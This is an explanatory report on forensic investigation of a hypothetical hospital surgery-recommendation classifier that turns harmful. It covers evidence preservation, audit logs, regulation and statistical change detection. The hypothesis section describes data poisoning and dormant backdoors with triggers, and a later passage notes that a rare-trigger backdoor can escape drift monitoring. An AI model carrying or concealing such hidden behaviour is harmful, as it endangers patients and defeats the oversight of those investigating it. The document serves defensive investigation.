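# Investigating a clinical AI system that starts recommending harmful surgery

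## A surgery-advice model that turns harmful and the explanations for it

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident, to a standard that the investigator can defend before a court or regulator. Many authors use the term to mean sorting through ordinary digital evidence with AI, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, reserve it for cases where the AI system itself is under examination. In one of the field's early cases, a hospital model that advises on surgery works well for a time and then starts to give harmful advice. Patients die, and investigators have to find out what changed and whether the change was deliberate.

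AI forensics is a young field. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the first working definition: the scientific and legal methods for gathering, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. They wanted an investigation to establish which events led to the failure, whether malicious actions caused it, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They took their standard from American courts, which consider whether an expert's procedure has been tested, has a known error rate, has passed peer review and is accepted by the relevant scientists.

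Baggili and Behzadan divided the work into four branches. Training forensics covers the data, the training settings and, for systems that learn by trial and error, the environment they practised in. Substrate forensics is mostly ordinary digital forensics on the machines and software that host the system. Application forensics deals with the product around the model, including its usage and login records. Model forensics has five parts. Investigators may need to check that a model is genuine (authentication), copy the behaviour of a model they cannot open (identification and extraction), work out who made a model and with which tools (ballistics), record its internal values while it runs (performance), or look for harmful behaviour that somebody has hidden in it (malware).

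These branches have remained separate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a fragmented field, with most studies tied to one kind of system or to an unstated assumption about what the investigator can access. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, object to the 2019 definition because it leaves out AI systems that never failed but still hold evidence, for instance because a criminal used one as a tool. That objection hardly applies to the hospital, where the system did fail and the 2019 questions are the right ones to ask.

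### The case

In *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022) present the hospital case as a thought experiment to show what such an investigator would face. They name no hospital or disease, report no data, and leave working out each explanation to future research.

In the story, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into fixed categories) receives a patient's age, quality of life, symptoms, medical and family history, and test results. It then chooses between microsurgery (an operation under a microscope), radiosurgery (a precisely aimed dose of radiation, with no incision) and active observation. For a while the system helps the medical staff make good decisions. Then its decisions suddenly turn bad, the staff become confused, and several patients die. A digital forensic investigator arrives to examine the system.

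The three options happen to match those for vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve that serves hearing and balance. The review *Machine learning for functional outcome prediction after vestibular schwannoma surgery* lists observation, stereotactic radiosurgery and microsurgery among the current ways to manage it. *Decision making on vestibular schwannoma treatment* (Profant, Bureš and colleagues, 2021) describes a real classifier, built in Prague, that predicts whether a patient needs active treatment or can stay under observation. It is simpler than the imagined system because it groups surgery and radiotherapy together.

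Wijethilake, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for personalized management of vestibular schwannoma*, tried a more cautious arrangement in London. Their software measured the tumours of 50 patients from scans, and a team of clinicians chose the treatment in a simulated version of the meeting where such cases are normally discussed. The neuroradiologist accepted the automatic measurements for 36 patients and redid some or all of them for the other 14. Edwards and colleagues are vague about who makes the decision. They write that their system "has to decide" on surgery, but also that it "helped medical staff make good decisions". An investigator would need to establish which was the case, because if clinicians had the last word, a bad recommendation did no harm until one of them acted on it, and the record of who accepted what would also be evidence.

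### From a patient's record to a recommendation

A classifier gets its behaviour from training. Profant and colleagues started with 388 check-up records from 93 patients and knew whether the doctors had chosen active treatment or more waiting after each check-up. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs agree with the known answers as often as possible. After cleaning the data, the team used half of it for training, 30% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to test the model on new cases. Given the tumour's grade and two kinds of hearing measurement, the model agreed with the doctors about 90% of the time, which is not quite the same as choosing what was best for the patient.

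*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes a running system at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, that illustrates what happens after a model is trained. The system estimates the risk that a heart patient will die or need an unplanned cardiac admission within two years. A surgery classifier would return a treatment instead of a risk, but the patient's data would go through much the same steps.

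A patient has an appointment this morning. Her laboratory results, medication and earlier visits are stored in the hospital's data warehouse, a database that combines records from several clinical systems. The feature pipeline is code that turns these records into features, the individual inputs that the model uses. Some features are direct copies, such as her latest blood pressure, and others are calculated. One is the sum of her earlier hospital contacts, each weighted by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of days since the contact. A visit yesterday counts almost fully, and a visit 100 days ago counts for 37%. If a programmer changed the code so that t was in hours, the visit 100 days ago would count for practically nothing, but the program would still run and the model would still return a score.

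The system then loads the trained model from a file, applies it to her features and writes a probability into her health record, next to the five features that influenced it most. For now the Amsterdam hospital runs the system silently, for research, and the probability does not guide her care.

That file is the model file, which holds a trained model's structure and its weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains how model files work in PyTorch, a common software package for building neural networks, which pass their input through successive layers of arithmetic. The core of the file is a table that pairs each layer with its learned numbers. Even the tiny example network in the tutorial has 62,006 of them. (The Amsterdam model consists of decision trees, so its learned numbers are cut-off values and scores, but "weights" can refer to both kinds.) PyTorch's recommended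 method saves only the numbers and leaves the structure in separate code, so an investigator who seizes the file alone may not have the whole model. Inkawhich also warns that a programmer who forgets the line that switches the network from training to use will get inconsistent results, even though the weights are intact.

PyTorch is a library, which is shared software that a system depends on and that other people usually write. Selder and colleagues list several libraries in their system, including pandas, NumPy, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Updating one of these can change the calculations around a model even when the model file stays the same.

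Software also keeps logs of what it did and when. In the live hospital system described in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a clinician's order triggers the model, a script pulls the features from the health-record database, and the system saves the model's estimates in a cloud database. *DEPLOYR*, the Stanford framework the system runs on, adds a module that tracks how well models perform over time. A hospital with records like these can look up what its model advised on a given day, when it might otherwise have to rely on what people remember.

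The last basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. According to NIST's glossary entry for *message digest*, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. For practical purposes, then, two files with the same hash are identical. But files with different hashes can still contain the same model weights. PyTorch switched to a new file format in version 1.6, so the same weights saved before and after that release would have different hashes and give the same advice.

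### The six explanations, and two more

Edwards and colleagues give their investigator six hypotheses and mark each one as malicious or benign:

- Somebody replaced the whole model (malicious).
- Somebody modified and poisoned the model gradually (malicious). Data poisoning means altering training data on purpose so that the model learns something harmful.
- The model was malicious from the start, and the harmful part lay dormant (malicious). The usual word for this is a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present.
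- The problem followed an update of the libraries or other software that the system depends on (benign).
- A recent code change caused a fault in feature extraction or in the preparation of the data (benign).
- New features made the model less accurate (benign).

The paper describes a trace for only the first of the six explanations. A `wget` or `git clone` command, which downloads a file or an entire code repository, may appear in the system logs or network traffic and show that a replacement model was downloaded. The repository may still hold the source code. The paper describes no similar trace for the other five, although its phrase "a recent code pull" implies that the version history would contain evidence for the fifth.

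The labels "malicious" and "benign" do not divide the explanations cleanly. An engineer can replace the model by mistake, for example by installing last year's version, and a saboteur can damage a feature pipeline on purpose. A `git clone` in a log is also weak evidence of malice, since engineers run that command every day. It seems better to treat the labels as guesses about the intent that usually lies behind each mechanism. Edwards and colleagues more or less accept this later, when they have the investigator ask who made a modification and whether that person was authorised. Their word "suddenly" also matters, because gradual poisoning should produce a gradual decline unless the damage built up somewhere else and reached the hospital in a single new version.

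Before any testing, Edwards and colleagues have the investigator establish where the model runs, who has access to it and to the host machine, what type of cloud service is involved (if any), and whether the host is properly protected and up to date. The answers determine where to look for evidence. A local system may hold evidence in its memory, while with a cloud service most of the evidence is in the cloud and only remnants are on the users' machines. The investigator then checks which library produced the model file, when the file last changed, and whether an adversary or a legitimate user changed it.

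They also recommend that staff keep the hashes of approved models in a read-only, offline database and regularly compare them with those of the models in use. This only helps if the hospital set up the database in advance. The comparison would expose a replaced file, but it would miss a library update, a broken feature pipeline, or a backdoor that was already in the approved model.

The authors also briefly suggest that the investigator search the host for malware, test whether logged inputs look like deliberate attempts to fool the model, plot the data to see whether it is noisy or inconsistent, and ask medical experts whether computed explanations of the model's decisions make sense. They acknowledge that the exact methods still need to be established.

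The list omits two possible explanations. The patients may now differ from those in the model's training data, which is called dataset shift. Or someone may have tampered with the inputs, causing an intact model to give wrong advice. Edwards and colleagues mention tampering in their abstract but not in their list of hypotheses.

### Why malice is hard to find in a model

In ordinary malicious software, a patient analyst can find the harmful instruction, such as code that deletes files or waits for a certain date. Edwards and colleagues point out that a malicious model need not contain any such instruction, because its harmful behavior can come from its weights. Suppose one of the 62,006 numbers in Inkawhich's small network is 0.31 and would have been 0.29 without an attacker's interference. Nothing about 0.31 looks malicious, and the harmful tendency may lie in thousands of numbers together.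 Model files also contain none of the programmer's own code, so investigators cannot identify the author by coding style.

Four years later the difficulty remains. Staeves and colleagues sorted the questions an investigator might ask about an AI system by whether existing forensic techniques can answer them. Established techniques can determine whether somebody replaced a model during deployment, but the field needs new ones to determine what a model's makers intended it to do. This is partly because developers try many training configurations and keep the most successful, so a given training choice does not reliably indicate an intention. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody gave it a property deliberately or the property emerged without anyone intending it.

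The two groups differ somewhat over tools that explain individual decisions. Edwards and colleagues expect good ones to reveal a lot, including adversarial behaviour. Staeves and colleagues object that nobody has evaluated these tools for forensic use or quantified the uncertainty in their results, which makes the results hard to defend in court. The objection seems sound, at least for a finding as serious as malice. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with version histories, audit results and other conventional documents, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort. Investigators may have access to the weights and training data, only to logs and settings, or only to inputs and outputs, and this limits what they can examine. If somebody did sabotage the hospital's model, the proof is more likely to come from records of who logged in, who changed a file and who had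 permission than from the weights.

### An invented hospital

Edwards and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's model advises on 200 cases a month and normally recommends surgery in 30% of them, or 60 patients. In one month the share rises to 48%, or 96 patients. These numbers are not typical of vestibular schwannoma. In the London simulation, the clinicians recommended surgery for two of the 50 patients at one meeting and for one at the other.

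The model has recommended 36 more operations than usual, but this is a net figure, not a count of wronged patients. Compared with what the system would have advised a month earlier, it may have moved 50 people towards surgery and 14 away from it, and the 14 could be the ones in danger. Many of the 96 patients presumably do need the operation.

A jump of this size doesn't point to an attacker either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment*, Sales, Gizaw and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose chatbots the scan reports of 35 patients with vestibular schwannoma and asked whether surgery was advisable for each. GPT-4 recommended it for 26 patients. Gemini recommended it for 13 and gave no answer for 6. The choice of model alone doubled the number of surgery recommendations for the same patients, though nobody was trying to harm them. These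 were 2024 models, and neither was a classifier built for the task, so the figures don't show how often a surgery model errs.

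## Securing logs, data and model files before they change

A hospital that suspects its surgery model is harming patients must first stop the model's recommendations from reaching clinicians. The quickest fix is to reinstall an earlier version or retrain the model, but either can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Suppose the engineers at the invented hospital roll the whole system back, and the share of surgery recommendations falls from 48% back to 30%. They now know that something in the newer version caused the jump. But a rollback often restores the model file, the libraries and the feature pipeline together, so they can't tell from the recovery which one was responsible, and they may have overwritten the only copies of the newer versions. Retraining is worse because it replaces the weights and, if somebody poisoned the training data, may teach the new model the same harmful pattern.

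It is safer to stop the model's output from reaching patient care and keep the rest of the system unchanged. In a system like Amsterdam's, which writes its result into the health record as a last step, staff can switch off that step. They leave the machine running, because turning it off empties its memory. They also pause anything that would change the system automatically, such as updates, scheduled retraining and jobs that delete old logs. Doctors choose treatments as they did before they had the model. If they can't manage without it, the hospital can install an older version on a separate machine.

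Under Article 89 of the European Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer investigating a serious incident may not alter the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause unless it has first informed the authorities. The rule binds the manufacturer but not the hospital, whose own IT staff could still wipe the server in good faith.

### What to copy first

Investigators of ordinary computers start with the evidence that disappears soonest, a rule called the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems with nine levels, from the most fleeting to the most stable. They had chatbots and AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) largely in mind, so some levels need translating for a hospital classifier:

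1. The memory of the graphics processor, which holds the model's intermediate calculations. The next request may overwrite it, and recovery usually depends on tools that somebody installed before the incident. A model made of decision trees often runs on an ordinary processor and leaves nothing here.
2. The exact input the model received. For a chatbot this is the full prompt, and for the surgery model it is one patient's set of features. Unless the system saves it, it usually vanishes with the request.
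3. Network traffic in transit, such as a request from the health-record system to a cloud server. Only a capture that is already running will record it.
4. The host machine's main memory, which contains the program that serves the model and sometimes a recoverable copy of the model itself.
5. Logs of requests, responses and errors. These are easy to copy if they exist, and often they don't.
6. The document store that a chatbot searches before it answers. The hospital's nearest equivalent is its data warehouse, which changes whenever a laboratory corrects a result.
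7. An agent's record of its own actions. A classifier takes none, but the software around it may record which clinician opened a recommendation and accepted it.
8. The weights, along with any checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
9. The training data, the code that prepared it, and the records of where both came from.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tested it on a set of real investigations. Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however informative the durable evidence might be. This rule needs adjusting in a hospital, because their ranking is based on how fast evidence decays when nobody touches it, and after several deaths people will be working on the system. One deployment command can overwrite a model file in seconds, while the logs might survive for months. Model files can also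 be small. At four bytes each, the 62,006 weights in Inkawhich's example network take up about 250 kilobytes. It makes sense to copy small model files at the very start, while a colleague captures the memory.

### The items to collect

Many of the items below come from Staeves and colleagues' catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, and have been adapted to the surgery model.

| Item | What it can show | How it disappears |
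|---|---|---|
| Shell history (commands typed on the server) | Downloads, file copies and restarts, in sequence | Users can edit or delete it, and it may lack times |
| Network logs | Connections to outside addresses and the amount of data sent | Routine deletion, sometimes within days |
| Deployment records | Which version went live, when, and from whose account | A change of deployment tool, or manual deletion |
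| Package list | The exact library versions on the machine | The next update |
| Container image (the software packaged with its libraries) | The environment the model ran in, which investigators can start again for tests | Clean-up jobs that remove unused images |
| Model files and checkpoints | The weights in use, and how they developed during training | The next deployment or training run |
| Training data snapshots | What the model learned from, and at which step the data changed | A fresh export that replaces the old one |
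| Feature-pipeline code | How patient records became features | Edits made directly on the server, outside version control |
| Prediction logs | The input, output, time and model version for each case | Retention limits, or nobody ever switched them on |
| Backups | Earlier states of everything above | Rotation, which overwrites the oldest copy |

Two copies of the same item are often more useful than one because an investigator can compare them. If the vendor still has the file it sent and the hospital has the file it received, any differences will show that something changed on the way. Staeves and colleagues consider such differences potentially essential evidence. They also note that developers sometimes rewrite part of a system in another programming language before it goes live, which can introduce errors or even a backdoor. The version the developers tested may therefore differ from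 the version that advised on patients, even though both have the same name.

Less obvious records can fill gaps. Operating systems may record that a data-preparation program ran, even after someone has deleted it. Cloud providers keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence left if investigators can't access the model. Complaints from surgeons are hard to analyse automatically, but a dated email about a third odd recommendation in one week can help show when the problem began.

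The copied prediction logs and training data contain health records, so the investigator's archive becomes another sensitive database. The hospital has to control who can open it.

### Hashes and the chain of custody

A copy is useful in court only if the investigator can show that nobody has altered it since it was made. For files that don't change, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend the ordinary forensic routine of computing a cryptographic hash on acquisition, storing the copy where nobody can modify it, and logging every transfer. This produces a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it.

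An entry for the surgery model might record that investigator A copied `surgery_model.pt` from the production server at 14:05 on 3 March, list the file's hash, and note that laboratory B received the file at 17:30. If the laboratory computes the same hash at 17:40, it has the same file.

The hash can't show whether the file was changed before 14:05. An attacker could have put the original model back that morning, in which case the investigator would preserve the original instead of the altered version. The hash also doesn't prove that this file produced the advice for a patient who died in February. Proving that would require a verifiable record that ties an output to the model version behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and list it as a missing capability.

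Databases are harder to preserve because their contents keep changing. The investigator has to export the data warehouse at a known time and hash the export. If the model used a blood result on Monday, the laboratory corrected it on Tuesday and the investigator made the export on Wednesday, the export may contain a value that the model never used. If the hospital has a prediction log that stored the model's input features, that log is a better record than the export because it contains the values the model used.

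Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that an AI system's behaviour may not be reproducible, even when the evidence has been faithfully preserved. This matters most for language models, which often generate text partly at random. A conventional classifier given the same features, weights and software should normally return the same answer. If the preserved surgery model fails to reproduce its logged advice, the investigator has probably missed something, perhaps a library version or a configuration file, and it is worth going back for it while it still exists.

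### Who can reach the evidence

The evidence an investigator can collect depends on how much access they are given. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's weights, training data and training process. Grey-box access covers the logs, settings and other traces of the deployed system, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and anything else visible from outside, such as response times.

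If the hospital bought its model, the vendor probably has white-box access, the hospital grey-box access and an outside regulator black-box access, at least until someone gives the hospital or regulator more. A hospital that trained its own model has white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real cases don't fit these categories neatly. A hospital may have the model file on its own server but never have seen the training data.

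They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The vendor traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm shows that a suspicious document in the assistant's store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful outputs but not its cause, and then learns that the vendor has already updated the model. Because the case is invented, the three confidence grades are only illustrative.

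The most fleeting evidence survives only if somebody set up a recording in advance, while the most stable and often most revealing evidence, the training data and its history, usually stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain. The hospital also faces the problem that the vendor may be at fault, and would then be investigating itself with records that nobody else can see.

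On the first day of the investigation, a hospital can send the vendor a written request to preserve the model version, training data and logs, since any later update makes the old behaviour harder to reproduce. A purchase contract that gives the hospital a right to this evidence would be better still, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for vendors to disclose it. Staeves and colleagues note that AI systems are often spread across several companies and rented servers, and that where a record is stored determines which country's legal process applies.

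### Where to start looking

The collected material can easily run to terabytes, and somebody has to decide what to read first. Staeves and colleagues offer a guide in their Forensic AI Life Cycle, or FALC. They took 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build AI systems and regrouped the steps by the traces each one leaves. The result has seven stages:

- governance and quality assurance, which includes policies, audits, tests and version histories
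- data acquisition
- data preparation, such as cleaning and labelling
- model development, which includes training
- model integration, where developers build the software around the model
- deployment
- use

Governance continues throughout the system's life. The other six stages have no fixed order, because developers repeat, mix and skip them. Staeves and colleagues also worried that arrows between the stages would tempt investigators to ignore later stages after finding a crime in an earlier one.

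They assess what current methods can do at each of the same stages. Collecting the traces is rarely a technical problem, since AI systems are computer programs and leave files in the usual places. Analysis is harder. Established techniques can show whether a model was replaced, who was accountable and when abnormal behaviour first appeared. Finding malicious changes in a large training set needs better tools, because there is too much data to read by hand and automatic anomaly detection is still unreliable. Methods for working out how a given change in the data would affect the finished model don't exist yet.

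This is why they advise examining the model last. If the hospital starts with the governance records, it might find that the model passed an audit in June and failed a routine test in September, which would narrow the search to three months of deployments. The advice concerns only the order of analysis, so an investigator can still copy the model file in the first minutes and examine it later.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), an early proposal from IBM, suggested that suppliers publish a declaration of how they built, trained, tested and deployed an AI service. A hospital with such a declaration would have a baseline to compare the system against, although the supplier would have written it and run the tests.

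Staeves and colleagues tried FALC on one real investigation, the American inquiry into the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car. They found 30 AI-related items in the public file, most of them policies, procedures and audits. This is only modest support for starting with paperwork. The inquiry examined the company's safety culture as well as its software, so its file was bound to contain many policies, and the team chose the case because it touched different stages. Paperwork also may not expose an insider, because a saboteur who is authorised to update the model can leave a normal approval behind.

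### What the law requires hospitals and vendors to record

Whether there are any logs to collect depends on decisions made long before the incident. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act sets a minimum for the future by requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, so the maker of a surgery model has some freedom in choosing what to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that engineers log each prediction, give every dataset version an identifier and number every training run, so that investigators can trace a bad output back to the data behind it.

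Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the hospital, to each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for this purpose. If the model wrongly recommends observation for a patient with a slow-growing tumour, the patient may come to harm years later, when the log of that recommendation is gone.

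None of these three duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. High-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by European safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A surgery model would normally fall in this second group if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The original Act gives earlier dates that no longer apply.

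The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. The Omnibus allows it to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law protects people at least equally well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. Those ranges include the vendor's duties under Articles 12 and 19 but not the hospital's under Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to keep logs that the AI Act no longer required the vendor's system to produce, although device law would then have to offer equivalent protection.

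A separate reform of the device rules could change more. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 3 December 2026, the day of the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspections, but the concern is reasonable for logs, because a hospital may have no records to investigate if no rule requires anyone to keep them.

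Even fully compliant logs might lack information needed to investigate the surgery case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but not how people worked with the system. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible or to oversight that nobody really exercised. Edwards and colleagues did not specify whether their model decided on surgery or only advised, and an ordinary prediction log would not show this either.

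In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. These audit controls can show who opened or changed a patient's record, which helps if somebody tampered with the model's inputs. The rule doesn't explicitly require hospitals to save a model's features or recommendations.

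The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software if it counts as a medical device. A hospital then has ten working days to report a death that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must send the report to the FDA and, if known, the manufacturer, and keep its file on the event for two years. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a list of the software components when they apply for approval. An investigator can use that list to see which libraries the vendor declared, but not which ones were running on the day the advice went wrong.

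### Proposals for auditable surgical AI

In *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, Mastari (2026) proposes designing surgical AI to produce better evidence. The system should base its medical claims on identifiable sources, use only material it has permission to use, record every refusal and its reason, and keep an audit trail that reveals tampering. The first two features suit a system that answers questions in text. The audit trail is the most useful feature for the surgery case, because that system is a classifier that picks one of three treatments and has no guideline passage to cite.

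Each log record in the trail includes the hash of the record before it. If somebody changes record 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 58, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. An intruder who controls the whole logging machine could recalculate every later hash too, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside. Mastari treats external timestamps and independent checks as optional, but they look close to essential for a hospital worried about tampering by an insider.

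Mastari also wants the trail to support reconstruction without exposing readable patient data. That protects privacy, but investigators need the actual feature values to rerun an old case. The hospital would have to store those values separately, under tighter access, and record their hash in the trail.

European law does not require any of the four features, as Mastari acknowledges. The paper reports no clinical data or tests, and its author runs a company that developed the specifications behind the proposal. The hash chain uses older, well-established methods of secure logging, so a hospital could adopt that part without waiting for the rest.

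## Showing that the system changed, and when

Once the evidence is safe, the investigator has to show that the system itself got worse. At the invented hospital, surgery recommendations rose from 60 a month to 96. An altered model could explain that, but so could chance, a month of sicker patients, or somebody falsifying the records the model reads. Asking who altered the model makes little sense until the investigator has ruled out the other explanations.

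### Why complaints and incident reports are not enough

Complaints and deaths usually start an investigation, but they are poor evidence of whether or when the system changed. People complain more after they hear about a death, and they notice some errors much sooner than others. If the system recommends operating on a tiny tumour, a surgeon will probably question it that day, while bad advice to wait may go unnoticed for years.

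National databases have the same weakness. American hospitals and manufacturers send the FDA over two million reports of suspected device harm a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. The agency's public database for these reports is called MAUDE. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to work out how often a problem occurs or whether it has become more common. Many events go unreported, and nobody has verified that the device caused the reported ones. There is also no count of how often people used each device, so twenty reports could come from a hundred uses or a million. The FDA scheduled MAUDE for replacement by a newer system in May 2026, but changing the database won't add information that nobody reported.

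*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them. Two reports were labelled "death", and in both the person reporting it indicated that the device was not to blame.

Even with better paperwork, the database could still miss some faults, because it collects single events and some faults are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If only 30 have it, the device is badly wrong, but no single healthy patient proves this, because each was given a 20% chance of being healthy. Similarly, a single needless surgery recommendation doesn't show whether a model is faulty, because a good model also makes some.

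Summary reports, in which a manufacturer covers several events at once, are also a problem. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* in which 57% of these reports identified no device or use problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

The number of reports can also differ greatly from the number of errors. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors use AI to sort real events from false alarms. Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or problems with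 the data display, and declined to explain each case fully. Medtronic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its conclusions. There could also have been more than 16 misses, since patients and doctors may not have noticed some.

Reuters counted 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A steep rise in reports, like the one after AI was added to the TruDi surgical device, does not establish that the AI was at fault.

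*ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, wants to collect better evidence and is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. Its representative Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. For the surgery model, the best starting point is the hospital's prediction log, which includes the recommendations that nobody complained about.

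### Finding the date

The investigator can first use the log to test whether chance could explain the jump. If each of 200 patients independently has a 30% chance of a surgery recommendation, the expected number is 60 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. The count would fall between 54 and 66 in roughly two months out of three. The hospital's count of 96 is 36 above the expected number, or about 5.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one month in a million.

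That calculation assumes that patients arrive independently, but a specialist clinic may send a batch of similar patients in the same week. If the hospital's past monthly counts had a standard deviation of 10, the jump would be 3.6 standard deviations, which is still unusual but much less extreme. If the log goes back far enough, it's better to calculate the standard deviation from the hospital's own past counts.

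A monthly total gives only a rough date. To narrow it down, the investigator can use a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures from the expected count until they become too large to ignore. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula for an upward change:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k)

Here x_i is this week's count, μ₀ is the expected count, and S_{i−1} is last week's running sum. The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, absorbs ordinary variation. The chart signals a change when S rises above a threshold h, commonly four standard deviations. A lower threshold catches changes sooner but produces more false alarms.

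With 50 cases a week, the surgery model should recommend 15 operations, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. That makes k about 1.6 and h about 13.

| Week | Surgery recommendations | Count minus 16.6 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 15 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | +6.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 25 | +8.4 | 14.8 |

The sum passes 13 in week 6, but the change began earlier. *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* describes the standard estimate of the change time, which is the last point at which the sum was zero. The sum was last zero in week 4, so the change probably took effect around the start of week 5. A few unusually high or low weeks could shift this estimate, so a window of a week or two on either side reflects the uncertainty better than a single date. The investigator should write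 the window down before opening the deployment records. Otherwise, they might pick an update that looks suspicious and then find a change in the chart to match it.

A sudden step like this one suggests that something took effect all at once, such as a replaced model file, a library update, new pipeline code or a new feature. Poisoning spread over many rounds of retraining, or a slowly ageing patient population, would more likely produce a gradual rise. If the weekly count rose by one each week, from 16 to 17 to 18 and so on, the same chart would not signal until the seventh week.

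Scattered single cases are harder to detect. A backdoor with a rare trigger, or an intruder who falsifies a few patients' records, might add one wrong surgery a week. That is less than the allowance of 1.6, so the sum would usually fall back to zero. The investigator then has to list the odd cases and look for something the patients share.

None of these shapes is conclusive. If the hospital installs an update in one clinic after another, a step will look like a slope. A new referral contract can change the mix of patients overnight, which can produce a step even if the system hasn't changed. A chart also doesn't show intent. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions that statisticians have retrospectively applied a related test to deaths in the Bristol children's heart surgery scandal and in the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his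 patients. An excess of deaths looks much the same on a chart in both cases.

### A higher surgery rate is not yet a higher error rate

At this stage the investigator can show that the model recommended surgery more often from about week 5, but not that it made more mistakes. The older version may have been too cautious, in which case some of the 36 extra operations were needed. Errors could also rise while the surgery rate stays at 30%, if the model starts recommending surgery for the wrong patients.

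Counting errors requires the right answers, which arrive late in medicine. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how this delay affects an alarm that depends on outcomes. The simulated mental health care model handled 300 cases a day, and the alarm was set to go off when the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate when outcomes were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when outcomes were a year late.

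Even a known outcome may not show whether the advice was wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that a clinical system's recommendation can change what happens to the patient, and no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a patient loses her hearing after surgery, she might also have lost it if doctors had monitored her instead of operating. A comparison group treated without the model would help, but creating one is often ethically or practically difficult.

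Statisticians have tried to adapt the cumulative-sum chart to this problem. The method in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) can work when conditional exchangeability holds. Roughly, this means that among patients with the same recorded features, those who received a treatment had the same prospects as those who didn't. That is doubtful for surgery, because surgeons also consider how frail a patient looks and what she wants, and the model's features may include neither.

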